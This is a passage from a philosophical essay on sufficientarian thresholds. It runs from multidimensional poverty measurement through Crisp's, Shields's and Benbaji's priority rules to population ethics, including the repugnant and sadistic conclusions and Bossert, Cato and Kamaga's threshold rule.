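| Cooking fuel | it cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Sanitation | it has no improved toilet of its own | 1/18 |
| Drinking water | it has no improved source within a 30-minute round trip | 1/18 |
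| Electricity | it has none | 1/18 |
| Housing | the home is made of inadequate materials | 1/18 |
| Assets | it lacks certain basic possessions | 1/18 |

The cutoff *k* is one third. If a household has an undernourished child, cooks with wood, and has neither electricity nor clean water nearby, its score is 1/6 + 3/18 = 1/3, so everyone in it counts as poor. If the child recovers and nothing else changes, the score falls to 1/6 and nobody in the household counts as poor.

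According to UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9 percent, are poor by this measure. Over half of the poor are children. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 51.4 percent of people are poor. Using the previous year's figures, Alkire and Selden (2026) showed in *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries* that the least developed countries had half of the poor but less than a fifth of the population covered.

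Like for like, the number of poor people rose by 51.5 million from the previous update, the first increase since the index began in 2010. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) attributes part of this to population growth. Only 13 countries had new estimates based on recent surveys. In the other 95, newer population figures alone added 15.8 million people to the count. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people who are poor fell but their number rose, because the population grew faster than poverty declined. *M*₀ depends on the share, so it can improve even as the number of poor people rises.

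Khaama Press' *UN Report Finds 1.2 Billion People in Poverty* (2026) gives Afghanistan a poverty rate of 64.9 percent and an average intensity of 55.5 percent, based on surveys from 2022 and 2023. Their product, *M*₀, is about 0.36. The maximum of 1 would mean that everyone in the country is deprived in every indicator.

These figures are only indirect evidence about capabilities. Surveyors record whether people are undernourished, which is a functioning, and infer that they had no real chance to eat properly. This inference is safe for most poor households, though it would misclassify someone on a hunger strike. Surveyors also record most indicators for the household as a whole, so they can miss a girl who eats less than her brothers. The ten indicators also leave out most of Nussbaum's list, so a country that jailed its critics but fed, housed and schooled everyone well could have an *M*₀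 of zero.

### One deprivation or a third of them

Like Nussbaum's approach, the method gives no credit for exceeding a cutoff, so a household with an excellent school nearby but no clean water still counts as deprived of water. But it does allow gains on some measures to offset a loss on another. If a household gains electricity, a toilet and clean water while one of its children drops out of school, its score stays the same. Nussbaum would say that the child now has a claim to education that the other improvements do not meet.

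The cutoff of one third also means that people can have several deprivations without counting as poor. A household that cooks with wood in a badly built home without electricity, clean water or a decent toilet may score only 5/18, which is below the cutoff. Under Nussbaum's rule, a single shortfall in any central capability counts. The nearest equivalent here would be to set *k* at 1/18, so that anyone with any deprivation counted as poor.

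Counting people with lower deprivation scores would raise the total considerably. Besides the 1.2 billion poor people, Khaama Press reports nearly 952 million who are vulnerable to poverty, meaning their scores are at least a fifth but less than a third. Together the two groups make up about a third of the population covered, and people with scores below a fifth would add to that share.

UNDP uses the higher cutoff because it is trying to identify acute poverty, and a single deprivation may be a survey error or a preference for cooking over a wood fire. Lacking electricity is also not in itself a shortfall in one of Nussbaum's capabilities. But the higher cutoff has an odd effect on priorities. Suppose two households of the same size lack electricity, and one has a score of 6/18 and the other 12/18. Connecting the first to the grid lowers its score to 5/18, so its contribution to the index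 falls from 6/18 per person to zero. Connecting the second lowers its contribution only from 12/18 to 11/18. An official who wanted to reduce *M*₀ as much as possible would connect the less deprived household, because the reduction would be six times as large. With *k* at 1/18, both connections would reduce *M*₀ by the same amount.

### Thresholds for people centuries away

Six years of schooling is an achievement where most adults cannot read, but it would be a very low standard for the year 2300. *Sufficiency re-examined* (2024) argues that public reasoning about capabilities would support a threshold above Nussbaum's minimum. The threshold would be the highest level a society's productive capacity could sustain for everyone, and overcoming hardship would be the first and most urgent step. Thresholds would then rise as societies became richer and learned more.

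A threshold that rises with wealth is attractive as a standard for governments. If a cheap treatment allowed everyone to live to 120 in good health, a government that withheld it from some citizens could not excuse itself by saying that they had reached 80. Ziegler's work suggests a reason for caution, however. He argues that hardly any resources on a crowded planet are free for the taking, so people should have to justify using more than a dignified life requires. A rising threshold would let them use more and more without justifying it.

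Rising thresholds have a worse problem when we use them to compare futures. Suppose a poor future can sustain a lifespan of 50 years for everyone, and everyone gets it. A rich future can sustain 120 years, but everyone gets only 110. The poor future meets its own threshold and the rich one doesn't, although people in the rich future live 60 years longer. A society could even meet its threshold by destroying enough of its productive capacity. To compare the two futures sensibly, we have to apply the same threshold to both.

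A threshold can stay fixed while the things people need to reach it change. Sen often cites Adam Smith's observation that a day labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the ancient Greeks and Romans had managed without linen. The capability to appear in public without shame stayed the same, but it came to require a linen shirt. Similarly, under Anderson's standard for education, people need more schooling to get a respectful hearing where everyone else has a degree. Length of life is a harder case because Nussbaum's list includes a life of normal length, and what is normal could change a great deal, especially if people alter their own biology.

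Nussbaum's procedure also relies on each society's own citizens to set its thresholds, and people born in five hundred years cannot vote or go to court today. If we choose their thresholds for them, we will probably leave out things they have good reason to want. Someone drawing up thresholds in 1700 would not have known about vaccines and would probably not have thought of votes for women. But if we leave the whole matter to them, adaptive preferences become a problem. If a government brought up its people to expect very little, they might set every threshold low even in an honest referendum.

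One compromise is for people today to set a floor that later generations may raise but not lower. It would include things we can be confident people will need, such as food, safety from assault, education and a say in how they are governed. Education and a political say would also help later generations see where the floor was too low and raise it. But a floor we can defend now would have to be modest, and many very different futures would meet it.

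## How should outcomes be ranked when some people fall short?

Hardly any society gets everyone over every threshold, so a threshold standard needs a way to compare outcomes in which people fall short by different amounts. For simplicity, suppose that the same people exist whatever we do, that a single number measures how well each person's life goes, and that 10 is enough. The number could instead measure one of Nussbaum's capabilities.

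### Nine to ten, or two to nine

Suppose the threshold is 10, one person is at 9, and another is at 2. We can raise the first to 10 or the second to 9. If we want as many people as possible to have enough, we should help the first person, because raising the second to 9 would still leave them short.

In his 1987 article *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, Harry Frankfurt gave the best case for counting how many people reach the threshold. Ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. An equal split gives everyone four units and they all die, while giving five units each to eight people keeps those eight alive. Counting works here because four units are no more use than none. But a life at 9 is usually much better than a life at 2, and a count doesn't reflect the difference. By that measure, it would even be better to take two points from the person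 at 2 to give one to the person at 9, who would then reach the threshold.

Adding up the shortfalls avoids this. The total starts at 1 + 8 = 9. Helping the person at 9 reduces it to 8, and helping the person at 2 reduces it to 2. But a point then counts the same anywhere below the threshold. If we can raise one person from 2 to 4 or another from 6 to 9, helping the second ranks higher because it reduces the total by three points instead of two, although the first person is much worse off.

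Squaring each shortfall before adding gives the worse off extra weight. If the threshold is 10, going from 2 to 4 lowers the sum of squares by 64 − 36 = 28, and going from 6 to 9 lowers it by 16 − 1 = 15. A rule of always helping the worst-off person first would go too far, as Roger Crisp (2003) shows in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*. He imagines one person in serious pain and a thousand others in pain almost as bad. Under this rule, we should give the first person a chocolate instead of relieving the pain of the other thousand.

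| Choice | Count | Total shortfall | Squared shortfalls | Worst off first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person from 9 to 10, or one from 2 to 9 | 9 to 10 | 2 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 2 to 9 |
| One person from 2 to 4, or one from 6 to 9 | tie | 6 to 9 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| One person from 2 to 3, or ten from 4 to 9 | tie | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 2 to 3 |

Squaring the shortfalls does badly in a case from Yitzhak Benbaji's *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006), though it looks like a reasonable compromise. A deadly disease will soon kill 100,000 young people. We can cure one of them or give all of them one very pleasant day, and the pleasant days add up to more well-being than the cure. Benbaji thinks we should choose the cure. Suppose the cure raises one person from 1 to the threshold of 10, and the pleasant day raises everyone from 1 to 1.0001. The cure reduces the total shortfall by 9, and the pleasant days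 reduce it by 10. If we square the shortfalls, the reductions are 81 and about 180. The extra weight for the worst off therefore weakens the case for the cure, because most of the cured person's gain comes at higher levels, where each point counts for less.

The cure does rank higher by the count, but only because the cured person reaches 10. If the cure left them at 9.9, it would not change the count.

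### Casal's two theses

These rules concern people below the threshold. Paula Casal distinguished two sufficientarian claims, and only the first is about such people. The positive thesis is that we have especially weighty reasons to make sure that people have enough. The negative thesis, as Colin Hickey puts it in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (2023), is that once everyone has enough, no distributive criteria apply to further benefits.

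Frankfurt held both views about money. In 1987 he wrote that inequality would have "no moral consequence" if nobody had too little. In *On Inequality*, a later restatement, he calls it a matter of "no special or deliberate concern", which sounds a little weaker.

Many people who reject thresholds can accept the positive thesis, including egalitarians and prioritarians. Prioritarians think that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, at every level. Sufficientarianism is usually distinguished by absolute priority below the threshold, the negative thesis above it, or both.

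Crisp arrives at both through two objections to prioritarianism. He gives a weight of 100 to raising someone's welfare from 1 to 2, 99 to raising it from 2 to 3, and so on down to 1 for the step from 100 to 101. Suppose ten poor people are at 1 and 15,000 rich people are at 98. We can either relieve the pain of the poor, which would bring each of them up to 51, or give each rich person a really good chocolate, which would raise them by one point. Relieving the pain is worth 3,775 per person, or 37,750 in total. Each chocolate is worth 3, but 15,000 of them are worth 45,000, so prioritarianism with these weights favours the chocolates. Steeper weights would not solve the problem, because a large enough number of rich people could still outweigh the poor.

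Crisp's other case is set in Beverly Hills, where we can give fine wine either to some rich people at welfare level 80 or to some super-rich people at level 90. He thinks it is absurd to give the rich any priority.

Crisp therefore sets a threshold at the point where an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. Below it, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, the more recipients there are and the larger the benefits are. Any non-trivial benefit below the threshold has absolute priority over benefits above it. Above the threshold nobody has priority, and Crisp suggests that we might simply add up the benefits.

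### A tenth of a point against a million people

Suppose we can either raise one person from 9 to 9.1 or raise a million people from 11 to 100. The million would gain 89 million points between them. Under absolute priority, we should still help the one person, even if we could help a billion others instead. In *Enough Is Too Much* (2022), Carl Knight argues that such priority is excessive, partly because it ignores how large the other benefits are and how many people would receive them.

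Crisp could call a tenth of a point trivial, but this helps him little. If each tenth is trivial and we decide about them one at a time, the million can win every time, and the person at 9 never gets the ten tenths needed to reach 10. Crisp also accepts the objectionable verdict when the benefit is not trivial. With a threshold of 25, he would raise one person from 22 to 24 rather than raise any number of people from 26 to 100. He argues that there is a special reason to help the worst-off person, because compassion applies to that person and not to the others.

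The appeal to compassion is a weak defense of the threshold. A compassionate person would ordinarily feel for someone with a severe headache, however well off that person was, but Crisp classifies this as mere benevolence. Larry Temkin objected that we also feel compassion for people who deserve to suffer, and Crisp replied that he meant a modified compassion that tracks just claims. Benbaji points out that this kind of compassion cannot help show which claims are just, since we would have to know that already. Using it to defend the threshold would therefore be circular.

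Animals make the difficulty worse. In another of Crisp's examples, the threshold is 5, a contented dog is at 3, and a thousand people in considerable pain are at 6. Better biscuits would raise the dog to 4, and pain relief would raise the people to 20. Under absolute priority, the dog's biscuits come before the people's pain relief. Crisp says he is prepared to take this view seriously.

A lower threshold would make absolute priority easier to accept, since few people would object to putting the relief of torture ahead of luxuries. But the lower we set it, the more people will be just above it who are still not doing well, and who get no priority over people living in bliss. Richard Arneson, a critic of thresholds, doubts that any level on a smooth scale could be the point at which a person has enough. When people above the threshold are still not doing well, Crisp's answer is to raise it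 until such cases stop being troubling. Benbaji objects that a threshold high enough to justify indifference above it is too high to justify absolute priority just below it.

### Inequality among people who have enough

Suppose everyone is at 55 in one future, while in another half the people are at 11 and half are at 99. Everyone has enough in both, and the totals are the same. According to the negative thesis, the distribution gives us no reason to choose the first. If we also add up benefits above the threshold, as Crisp suggests, raising the better-off half from 99 to 100 would make the unequal future better than the equal one.

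The Beverly Hills case is supposed to make this acceptable, but that case is about rich people, and the people at 11 have barely enough. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, disputes the case itself. He thinks undeserved inequality is unfair wherever it occurs, though it matters more at low levels than at high ones. On his view, giving the wine to the super-rich could be unfair, but not unfair enough to worry about.

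Hickey offers a different explanation. Following Hume and Rawls, he takes principles of justice to apply only under moderate scarcity, when there is enough to make cooperation worthwhile but not enough to satisfy everyone's claims. A world whose only remaining question is who gets the fine wine does not meet that condition. We may be unconcerned about the wine only because principles of justice no longer apply there. If so, we can learn little from the case about inequality in ordinary societies, though it could still be relevant to an extremely rich future.

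A sufficientarian can object when inequality above the threshold pushes people below it, as it can with political influence. But if the people at 11 have secure political rights and nobody looks down on them, the sufficientarian has to accept the inequality or give up the negative thesis.

### Shields's shift

Liam Shields keeps the positive thesis but replaces the negative one with what he calls the shift thesis: once people have enough, our reasons to benefit them further suddenly start to weaken at a different rate. One possible explanation is that some of these reasons can be fully satisfied. For example, our reason to make sure that people can run their own lives is fully satisfied once they can, while other reasons to benefit them remain.

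For example, suppose that a point has a weight of 20 for a person at 0. The weight falls by 1 with each point up to the threshold and by 0.1 with each point above it, so it is 10 at the threshold and 1 at a level of 100. Raising one person from 9 to 9.1 is worth about 1.1, and raising someone from 11 to 100 is worth about 485, so helping the million ranks far higher. Because the weights keep falling above the threshold, the future in which everyone is at 55 also ranks above the unequal one.

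This answers both objections, but the threshold now makes very little difference. A point is worth 10.1 to a person at 9.9 and 9.99 to a person at 10.1. Shields's thesis allows much sharper changes in weight, but as long as the weights are finite and benefits above the threshold count for something, the problem in Crisp's chocolates example returns. With the weights in the example, raising one person from 1 to 10 is worth 130.5 and raising someone from 98 to 99 is worth 1.15, so chocolates for 114 very well-off people would outweigh rescuing one person from misery.

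This version of sufficientarianism is a maximizing standard with extra weights. What Benbaji calls weak sufficientarianism is another, in which the priority given to the worse off falls gradually to zero at the threshold. More generally, he describes both prioritarianism and sufficientarianism as versions of weighted utilitarianism.

### Several thresholds

Benbaji argues for at least three thresholds, none of them absolute. One is the level below which a human being loses the mental capacities that make them a person. Another separates pain from its absence, and the highest separates ordinary benefits from luxuries.

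Benbaji answers Arneson that a smooth scale can hide differences in kind. Suppose a pill could either spare one person a painful experience, raising that moment of their life from −1 to 0, or give someone else a great pleasure worth 10. Benbaji thinks the person in pain should get the pill. If it would only raise a third person from 0 to 1, he thinks that person would have no special claim over the one who could gain 10. Both of the smaller gains are one point, but he treats them differently because the first ends a pain.

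On this view, a benefit matters more when the person who receives it is below more thresholds. With thresholds at 10 and 90, people at 11 have priority over people at 99, so some inequalities among those who have enough still matter. Oddly, though, someone at 11 has no priority over someone at 89, who does have priority over someone at 91.

Benbaji responds to the chocolates case by holding that the size of a benefit matters more than the number of people who receive it, so one large benefit can outweigh many small ones that add up to more. This gives the answer he wants about the cure, and it takes him further from maximizing than the extra thresholds do. But it causes trouble when we rank whole futures.

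| Future | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Q | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| R | 13 | 11 | 12 |

Cleo is two points better off in P than in Q, while Ana and Ben are each one point better off in Q. If a two-point benefit to one person outweighs one-point benefits to two others, P is better than Q. By the same rule, Ben's two-point benefit makes Q better than R, and Ana's makes R better than P. Each future is worse than one of the others, so none of them is best.

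We could avoid the circularity by measuring all benefits from the current positions of Ana, Ben and Cleo. That would work for a government choosing between policies for its present citizens, but not for people born in three hundred years, because they have no current position to measure from.

Robert Huseby uses a second threshold differently. In 2020 he proposed that the negative thesis might apply only above a level separate from those for basic needs and contentment, perhaps far higher than the point at which people have enough. Anyone below that level would have absolute priority over anyone above it. If the level is 90, Huseby can prefer helping people at 11 to helping people at 99. But he would also have to raise one person from 89 to 89.1 before raising a million people from 91 to 100, and it is hard to see what would justify that priority at such high levels.

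### A floor and a ceiling

Ingrid Robeyns has also proposed an upper limit on what people may own. She coined the term "limitarianism" for the view that it is wrong to have too much. She argues that the money of the extremely rich could meet other people's urgent needs while sacrificing little of moral importance, and that great wealth undermines political equality.

Hickey argues that sufficientarians should combine such a ceiling with their floor. Suppose a person needs a little under $15,000 a year to have enough, and the ceiling is somewhere below $1,000,000. The difference between $60,000 and $65,000 may not matter, but the difference between $15,000 and $1,000,000 does. Hickey also suggests that a floor may already imply a ceiling. If ten people share thirty units and each is entitled to two, nobody can rightfully have more than twelve, because the other nine are entitled to eighteen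 between them.

That ceiling is very high. Hickey's argument would give no reason to object if one person had twelve units and everyone else had two. He leaves open where a stricter limit should be, but thinks it may be lower than we expect because so many urgent needs are unmet.

Unlike maximizing, a ceiling limits what people may keep, even if letting them keep more would produce a larger total. It is less useful for comparing futures. Robeyns designed it for a world in which many people lack necessities, and her argument from unmet needs no longer applies once everyone has enough. The argument about political equality could still apply. But the ceiling limits wealth rather than well-being, and the people at 99 in the unequal future may owe their well-being to health or friendship.

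### What remains of the alternative to maximizing

With a fixed population, minimizing the total shortfall is the same as maximizing total well-being with each person's level capped at 10. A person at 11 and a person at 100 both count as 10. The count can also be written as a total, with 1 for each person who has enough and 0 for everyone else. Both rules therefore have the form of a maximizing standard, but in practice they differ greatly from the usual one. Once everyone has reached 10, neither rule counts any further improvement.

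| Rule | One person from 9 to 9.1, or a million from 11 to 100 | Everyone at 55, or half at 11 and half at 99 | Is it a sum over people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being | the million | tie | yes |
| Count | tie | tie | yes |
| Total shortfall | the one person | tie | yes |
| Crisp, if 0.1 is not trivial and benefits add up above 10 | the one person | tie | no, because of absolute priority |
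| Shields, with the weights above | the million | everyone at 55 | yes |
| Benbaji, with thresholds at 10 and 90 | the million | everyone at 55 | no, because size matters more than numbers |

Crisp's rule differs from maximizing total well-being only while somebody is below the threshold and we can help them. It gives those people absolute priority, which no finite weight on their benefits can reproduce, as the comparison between futures B and C showed for separate capabilities. Once everyone is above the threshold, Crisp suggests adding up benefits, which is the same as maximizing total well-being.

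A defender of thresholds must therefore choose which of three problems to accept. Under absolute priority, a gain of a tenth of a point for one person can justify depriving a million people of most of what they could have had. Under finite weights, enough small benefits to the well-off can outweigh one person's misery. Giving the size of a benefit more importance than the number of people who receive it can avoid both problems, but the ranking of futures may then be circular. The problem with absolute priority seems hardest to accept when the person is at 9 and easiest when the person is at 1. This favors absolute priority for a low threshold, such as freedom from severe deprivation, and finite weights above it. The result would protect much less than Nussbaum's full list.

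## Can thresholds compare futures of different population size?

So far we have compared futures in which the same people exist. Long-term choices usually change how many people will ever live, for example by affecting wars, epidemics or birth rates. To compare futures with different population sizes, we need to know whether an extra life can make a future better and, if so, how good that life has to be.

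We can keep the scale on which 10 is enough and put 0 at the neutral level. A life at 0 is as good for the person living it as a life without experiences. A life at 1 is barely worth living.

### The repugnant conclusion

Anyone who ranks futures by total well-being has to prefer a hundred billion people with a well-being of 1 each to a billion people with a well-being of 90 each, because the totals are 100 billion and 90 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, states it generally as the claim that for any population of people with very high welfare, there is a better one in which everyone's welfare is positive but very low.

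The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the conclusion. He suspects that people who find it repugnant imagine lives barely worth living as too gloomy, when such lives may be much like our own. Zameska (2020), in a commentary on Tännsjö's book about health-care priorities, doubts this because people who suffer terrible losses often still find their lives worth living, which they could hardly do if their lives had been barely worth living before.

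Tännsjö also argues for the conclusion in small steps. A population of a billion people at 100 could first gain another billion at 80, with nobody else affected. Levelling everyone at 91 would then give the worse off 11 points each and take 9 from each of the better off. Both steps look like improvements, and enough steps like these lead to a huge population at 1. Zameska replies that a sufficientarian can accept these steps down to the threshold but no further. A step that leaves people at 9 creates people who do not have enough, which is a reason not to take it.

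Ranking futures by average well-being also avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it has worse results in other cases. Kyllönen's *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* describes one such case. A future with one person in constant torture ranks below a future with millions of people in slightly milder torment, because the second has a higher average.

### Critical levels and the sadistic conclusion

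In 1984 the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed a critical level, the level of well-being at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Critical-level utilitarians subtract this level from each person's well-being and add up the results. With a critical level of 10, the billion people at 90 score 80 billion and the hundred billion people at 1 score −900 billion, so the first future ranks higher.

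This leads to what Arrhenius named the sadistic conclusion, that adding people whose lives are worse than neutral can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. Suppose the threshold is 10 and we have to add either 100 people at 9 or one person at −1. The 100 people contribute −1 each, or −100 in total, and the one person contributes −11, so this view implies that we should add the person whose life is bad for them.

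No critical level avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. If the level is at or below neutral, every life above neutral adds value, so enough lives barely worth living will outweigh any number of excellent ones. If it is above neutral, some lives worth living count as negative, and adding enough of them is worse than adding one bad life.

### A rule with two steps

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, found a way around this dilemma by combining a critical level with a threshold. Their rule, generalized critical-level sufficientarianism, formalizes part of Crisp's view. To compare two futures:

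1. For each person below the threshold, take g(u) − δL, where u is the person's lifetime well-being. Add up the results. The future with the larger sum is better, whatever happens to everyone else.
2. If the two sums are equal, take g(u) − δH for each person at or above the threshold and add up the results. The future with the larger sum is better.

The function g converts well-being into moral value. Below the threshold it rises less and less steeply, so an extra point of well-being adds more value when it goes to someone worse off. The constant δL is at least as high as any value of g below the threshold. Each person below the threshold therefore contributes a negative amount, which people who have enough cannot offset. The constant δH is the value of g at the critical level, so people who have enough contribute a positive amount only if they are above that level.

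The choice of δL determines how much the number of people below the threshold matters compared with how far below it they are. If δL is very large, the first step comes close to simply counting the people below the threshold, as Frankfurt proposed. Bossert and colleagues prefer to set δL as low as possible, at the value that g approaches just under the threshold. With a higher value, it could be wrong to take a little from someone who barely has enough and give it to someone far worse off, simply because two people would then be below the threshold instead of one.

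### Why the critical level cannot be below the threshold

Bossert and colleagues prove that the critical level cannot lie between neutral and the threshold if we accept absolute priority and the strong Pareto principle, which holds that an outcome is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off. This rules out, for example, a critical level of 8 with a threshold of 10, which might seem natural because adding a person at 9 would then be a small improvement.

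1. Start with one person at 5. Adding someone at 8 makes things neither better nor worse.
2. By the Pareto principle, adding someone at 9 is better than adding someone at 8. So a population at 5 and 9 is better than one person at 5.
3. Under absolute priority, people below the threshold settle the ranking even when others have enough. So a population at 5, 9 and 20 is better than one at 5, 12 and 20.
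4. But the second of these populations differs from the first only because one person is at 12 instead of 9. By the Pareto principle, the second must be better.

The last two steps contradict each other, so the critical level must be at or above the threshold. Adding anyone below the threshold therefore makes a future worse, even if that person is glad to be alive.

There is some reason to set the critical level higher than the threshold. If both are 10 and g is the person's well-being, a billion people at 100 contribute 90 billion at the second step, while a hundred billion people at 11 contribute 100 billion. Something like the repugnant conclusion then returns just above the threshold. Zameska would not object, since he sees nothing repugnant about a world in which everyone has a decent life. Anyone who does object can raise the critical level to 30, but then adding people at 11 would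 make a future worse even though they all have enough.

### Avoiding both conclusions

Bossert and colleagues work out which combinations avoid the two conclusions.

| Threshold | Critical level | Avoids the repugnant conclusion? | Avoids the sadistic conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above neutral | Above neutral | Yes | No |
| At neutral | Above neutral | Yes | Yes |
| At neutral | At neutral | No | Yes |
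| Below neutral | Above neutral | Yes | No |
| Below neutral | At neutral | No | Yes |
| Below neutral | Below neutral | No | No |

A critical level above neutral avoids the repugnant conclusion because lives at 1 then count against a future, however many there are. Avoiding the sadistic conclusion as well requires a threshold exactly at neutral. If the threshold is 0 and the critical level is 10, one person at −1 counts against a future in the first step of the comparison, while people at 9 count only in the second. No number of people at 9 can therefore be worse than one person whose life is bad.

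This improves on critical-level utilitarianism, but it has drawbacks. Adding a person at 9 still makes a future slightly worse, and no number of people at 50 can make up for one person at −1.

### A threshold set by dignity

Nussbaum cannot use this solution. In her view, someone who has no say in politics or never learned to read lacks something that dignity requires, but they may still have a life well worth living. A threshold based on dignity therefore lies well above neutral and, as the table shows, it leads to the sadistic conclusion. Lowering the threshold to neutral would abandon the idea behind it. As Zameska notes, sufficientarians want people's lives to be good enough, which is more than being worth living.

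Suppose the threshold is 10, g(u) = u, and δL = 10. Adding 100 people at 9 contributes −100 at the first step, while adding one person at −1 contributes −11. Adding the one person with a bad life is again better, and it would still be better if only twelve people were added at 9.

A linear g is too simple for the theory, because it gives no extra weight to people who are worse off. If we square the shortfalls, the person at −1 contributes −121 and the 100 people at 9 contribute −100 in total, so adding the 100 people is now better, though adding 122 people at 9 would still be worse. A more steeply curved g raises the number of people at 9 needed to make adding them worse, but some number is always enough.

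Counting the people below the threshold makes the problem worse. Zameska defends a rule that first minimizes their number and uses the size of their shortfalls only to break ties. Under this rule, adding two people at 9 is worse than adding one person at −1,000.

A second threshold would help. Kyllönen credits Robert Huseby with suggesting that lives below neutral could be worse than any number of lives that are worth living but not good enough. With thresholds at 0 and 10, one person at −1 would be worse than any number of people at 9, and Nussbaum could keep her threshold at 10. But she would have to accept a second absolute priority, so moving one person from −0.1 to 0 would matter more than moving any number of people from 1 to 9.

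### Ten billion people and one more

Critical-level utilitarianism already leads to the sadistic conclusion, but absolute priority adds a separate problem. Suppose one future has ten billion people at 50 and one person at 9, and another has a single person at 10. At the first step, the large future scores −1 and the small one scores 0. The small future therefore ranks as better, and the ten billion people at 50 have no effect on the ranking.

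| Comparison | Total well-being | Critical level 10, no threshold | Threshold 10, critical level 10 | Threshold 0, critical level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion at 90, or a hundred billion at 1 | the hundred billion | the billion | the billion | the billion |
| Add 100 people at 9, or one at −1 | the 100 | the one | the one | the 100 |
| Ten billion at 50 plus one at 9, or one person at 10 | the ten billion and one | the ten billion and one | the one person | the ten billion and one |
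| Ten billion at 50 plus one at −1, or one person at 10 | the ten billion and one | the ten billion and one | the one person | the one person |

Huseby calls this the lexicality objection, and Kyllönen gives a version with animals. In it, a future where billions of people live in bliss but one person has slightly less than enough ranks below a future containing only two lizards basking in the sun, provided the lizards have enough by lizard standards.

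Huseby answers that adding up well-being is worse, because it can rank a future full of lives barely worth living above one in which everyone flourishes, even if the first future also contains a great deal of misery. This is a good reply to someone who adds up well-being from the neutral level, but a weaker one to a critical-level utilitarian, who counts lives barely worth living as negative and still ranks the ten billion above the one.

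Kyllönen adds that the practical lesson is to help the person who falls short, and that nobody needs to praise the lizards. That is sensible advice when we can help, but it does not settle the choice between a large future with some shortfalls and a much smaller one without any.

### The empty future

Bossert and colleagues' rule compares lists of well-being levels for n people, where n is a positive whole number, so it does not rank an empty future. But if one person at 10 is better than ten billion and one people, an empty future might also be better than the larger population.

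An empty future would be easy to rank. A sum over nobody is 0, so it would score 0 at both steps. It would rank above the future with ten billion people at 50 and one at 9, but below a future with ten billion people at 50 and nobody below the threshold.

The problem remains even if the empty future is excluded, because people have already lived. In one possible history, the last people alive at some date live out their lives in comfort and have no children. Another history continues with ten billion more people at 50 and one at 9. Both contain people, so the rule ranks them. Their shortfalls are the same up to that date, but the person at 9 adds one to the longer history, so the rule ranks the shorter history higher.

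A violent end to humanity would cut billions of lives short and leave many of those people below the threshold. But a long enough future would probably contain even more total shortfall, and then the rule would favour the violent end as well.

Paula Casal raised the related objection that a threshold would make a world with no people better than one with any number of people just below it. Zameska accepts this and says he would happily choose the empty world over the repugnant one. But we do not have to choose between those two. A critical-level utilitarian also avoids the repugnant conclusion, and would prefer the empty world only if people in general were below 10, not because one in ten billion was. The philosopher Simon Knutsson goes further and holds that the best possible population size is zero, but he also denies that positive welfare exists, which few people who care about capabilities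 would accept.

### One scale and ten capabilities

Bossert and colleagues measure lifetime well-being on one scale. They regard a version for capabilities as a legitimate alternative but do not pursue it. A person's capability is a set of possible functionings, so that version would compare distributions of sets instead of distributions of numbers.

Other formal work covers parts of the gap. *Haves and Have-Nots* (Chambers and Ye, 2023) ranks allocations of several goods by how many people have a sufficient bundle, but for a fixed society. *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy* (Nakada and Sakamoto, 2024) allows several thresholds, but all on a single scale of utility. Neither paper provides a way to compare populations of different sizes by ten separate capabilities.

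*Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025) does not fill the gap either, despite its title. Its threshold is a margin between the scores of two whole populations, and the theory does not classify any individual as having enough or too little. Suppose the critical level is 10 and the margin is 50. Ten people at 14 score 40, because each is 4 above the critical level, and one person at 11 scores 1. The difference of 39 is smaller than the margin, so neither population counts as at least as good as the other.

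Using ten capabilities would probably make the empty-future problem harder. If any shortfall in any central capability puts a person below the threshold, there are ten ways to fall short. Suppose each person has a 99.9 percent chance of meeting each threshold, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all ten is about 99 percent, so around 100 million people in a population of ten billion would fall short. Even if the chance of missing each threshold were one in a billion, we should expect about 100 such people. And some people, like Sesha Kittay, cannot reach every threshold whatever society does. Almost any large future would therefore rank below a peaceful end to humanity.

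### Possible repairs

A defender of thresholds could apply them only to people who will exist whatever we choose. The extra ten billion and one people would then count neither for nor against a future, but someone whose life was pure misery wouldn't count either. *How important is population ethics* (2014) observes that many philosophers who think adding a happy person doesn't improve the world still think adding a miserable one makes it worse. If we say the same about people below the threshold, one person at 9 again counts against a future, while the ten billion still don't count. The restriction also leaves very little to judge in the distant future, because our choices affect which people are born (the non-identity problem).

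Softening the priority on shortfalls works better for large populations. Suppose that a point below the threshold matters 1,000 times as much as a point above it, and that the critical level is 10. One person at 9 contributes −1,000 and ten billion people at 50 contribute 400 billion, so this future is much better than an empty one. But each person at 9 cancels out 25 people at 50, so an empty future would still be better if more than one person in 26 were at 9. The sadistic conclusion also remains, because adding one person at −1 (−11,000) is better than adding 100 people at 9 (−100,000). And with finite weights, the standard is again a form of maximizing.

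We could also give humanity's survival a value of its own. Kyllönen comes close to this by adding a threshold for population size. Conservation biologists estimate how many animals a population needs in order to have, for example, a 95 percent chance of lasting a century. Kyllönen similarly asks how large a population has to be for its members to flourish. This threshold gives us a reason to avoid a dwindling last generation with nobody to look after it, but no reason to prefer a long history to a short one if the last generation would be comfortable, because Kyllönen values population size only for what it does for the population's members.

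We could go beyond Kyllönen and value survival for its own sake, but we would then have to rank it against shortfalls. If shortfalls keep absolute priority, survival only breaks ties, and one person at 9 still determines which future is better. If survival has absolute priority, a future of universal misery is better than a peaceful end. Any position in between requires weighing survival against shortfalls, so neither can have absolute priority.

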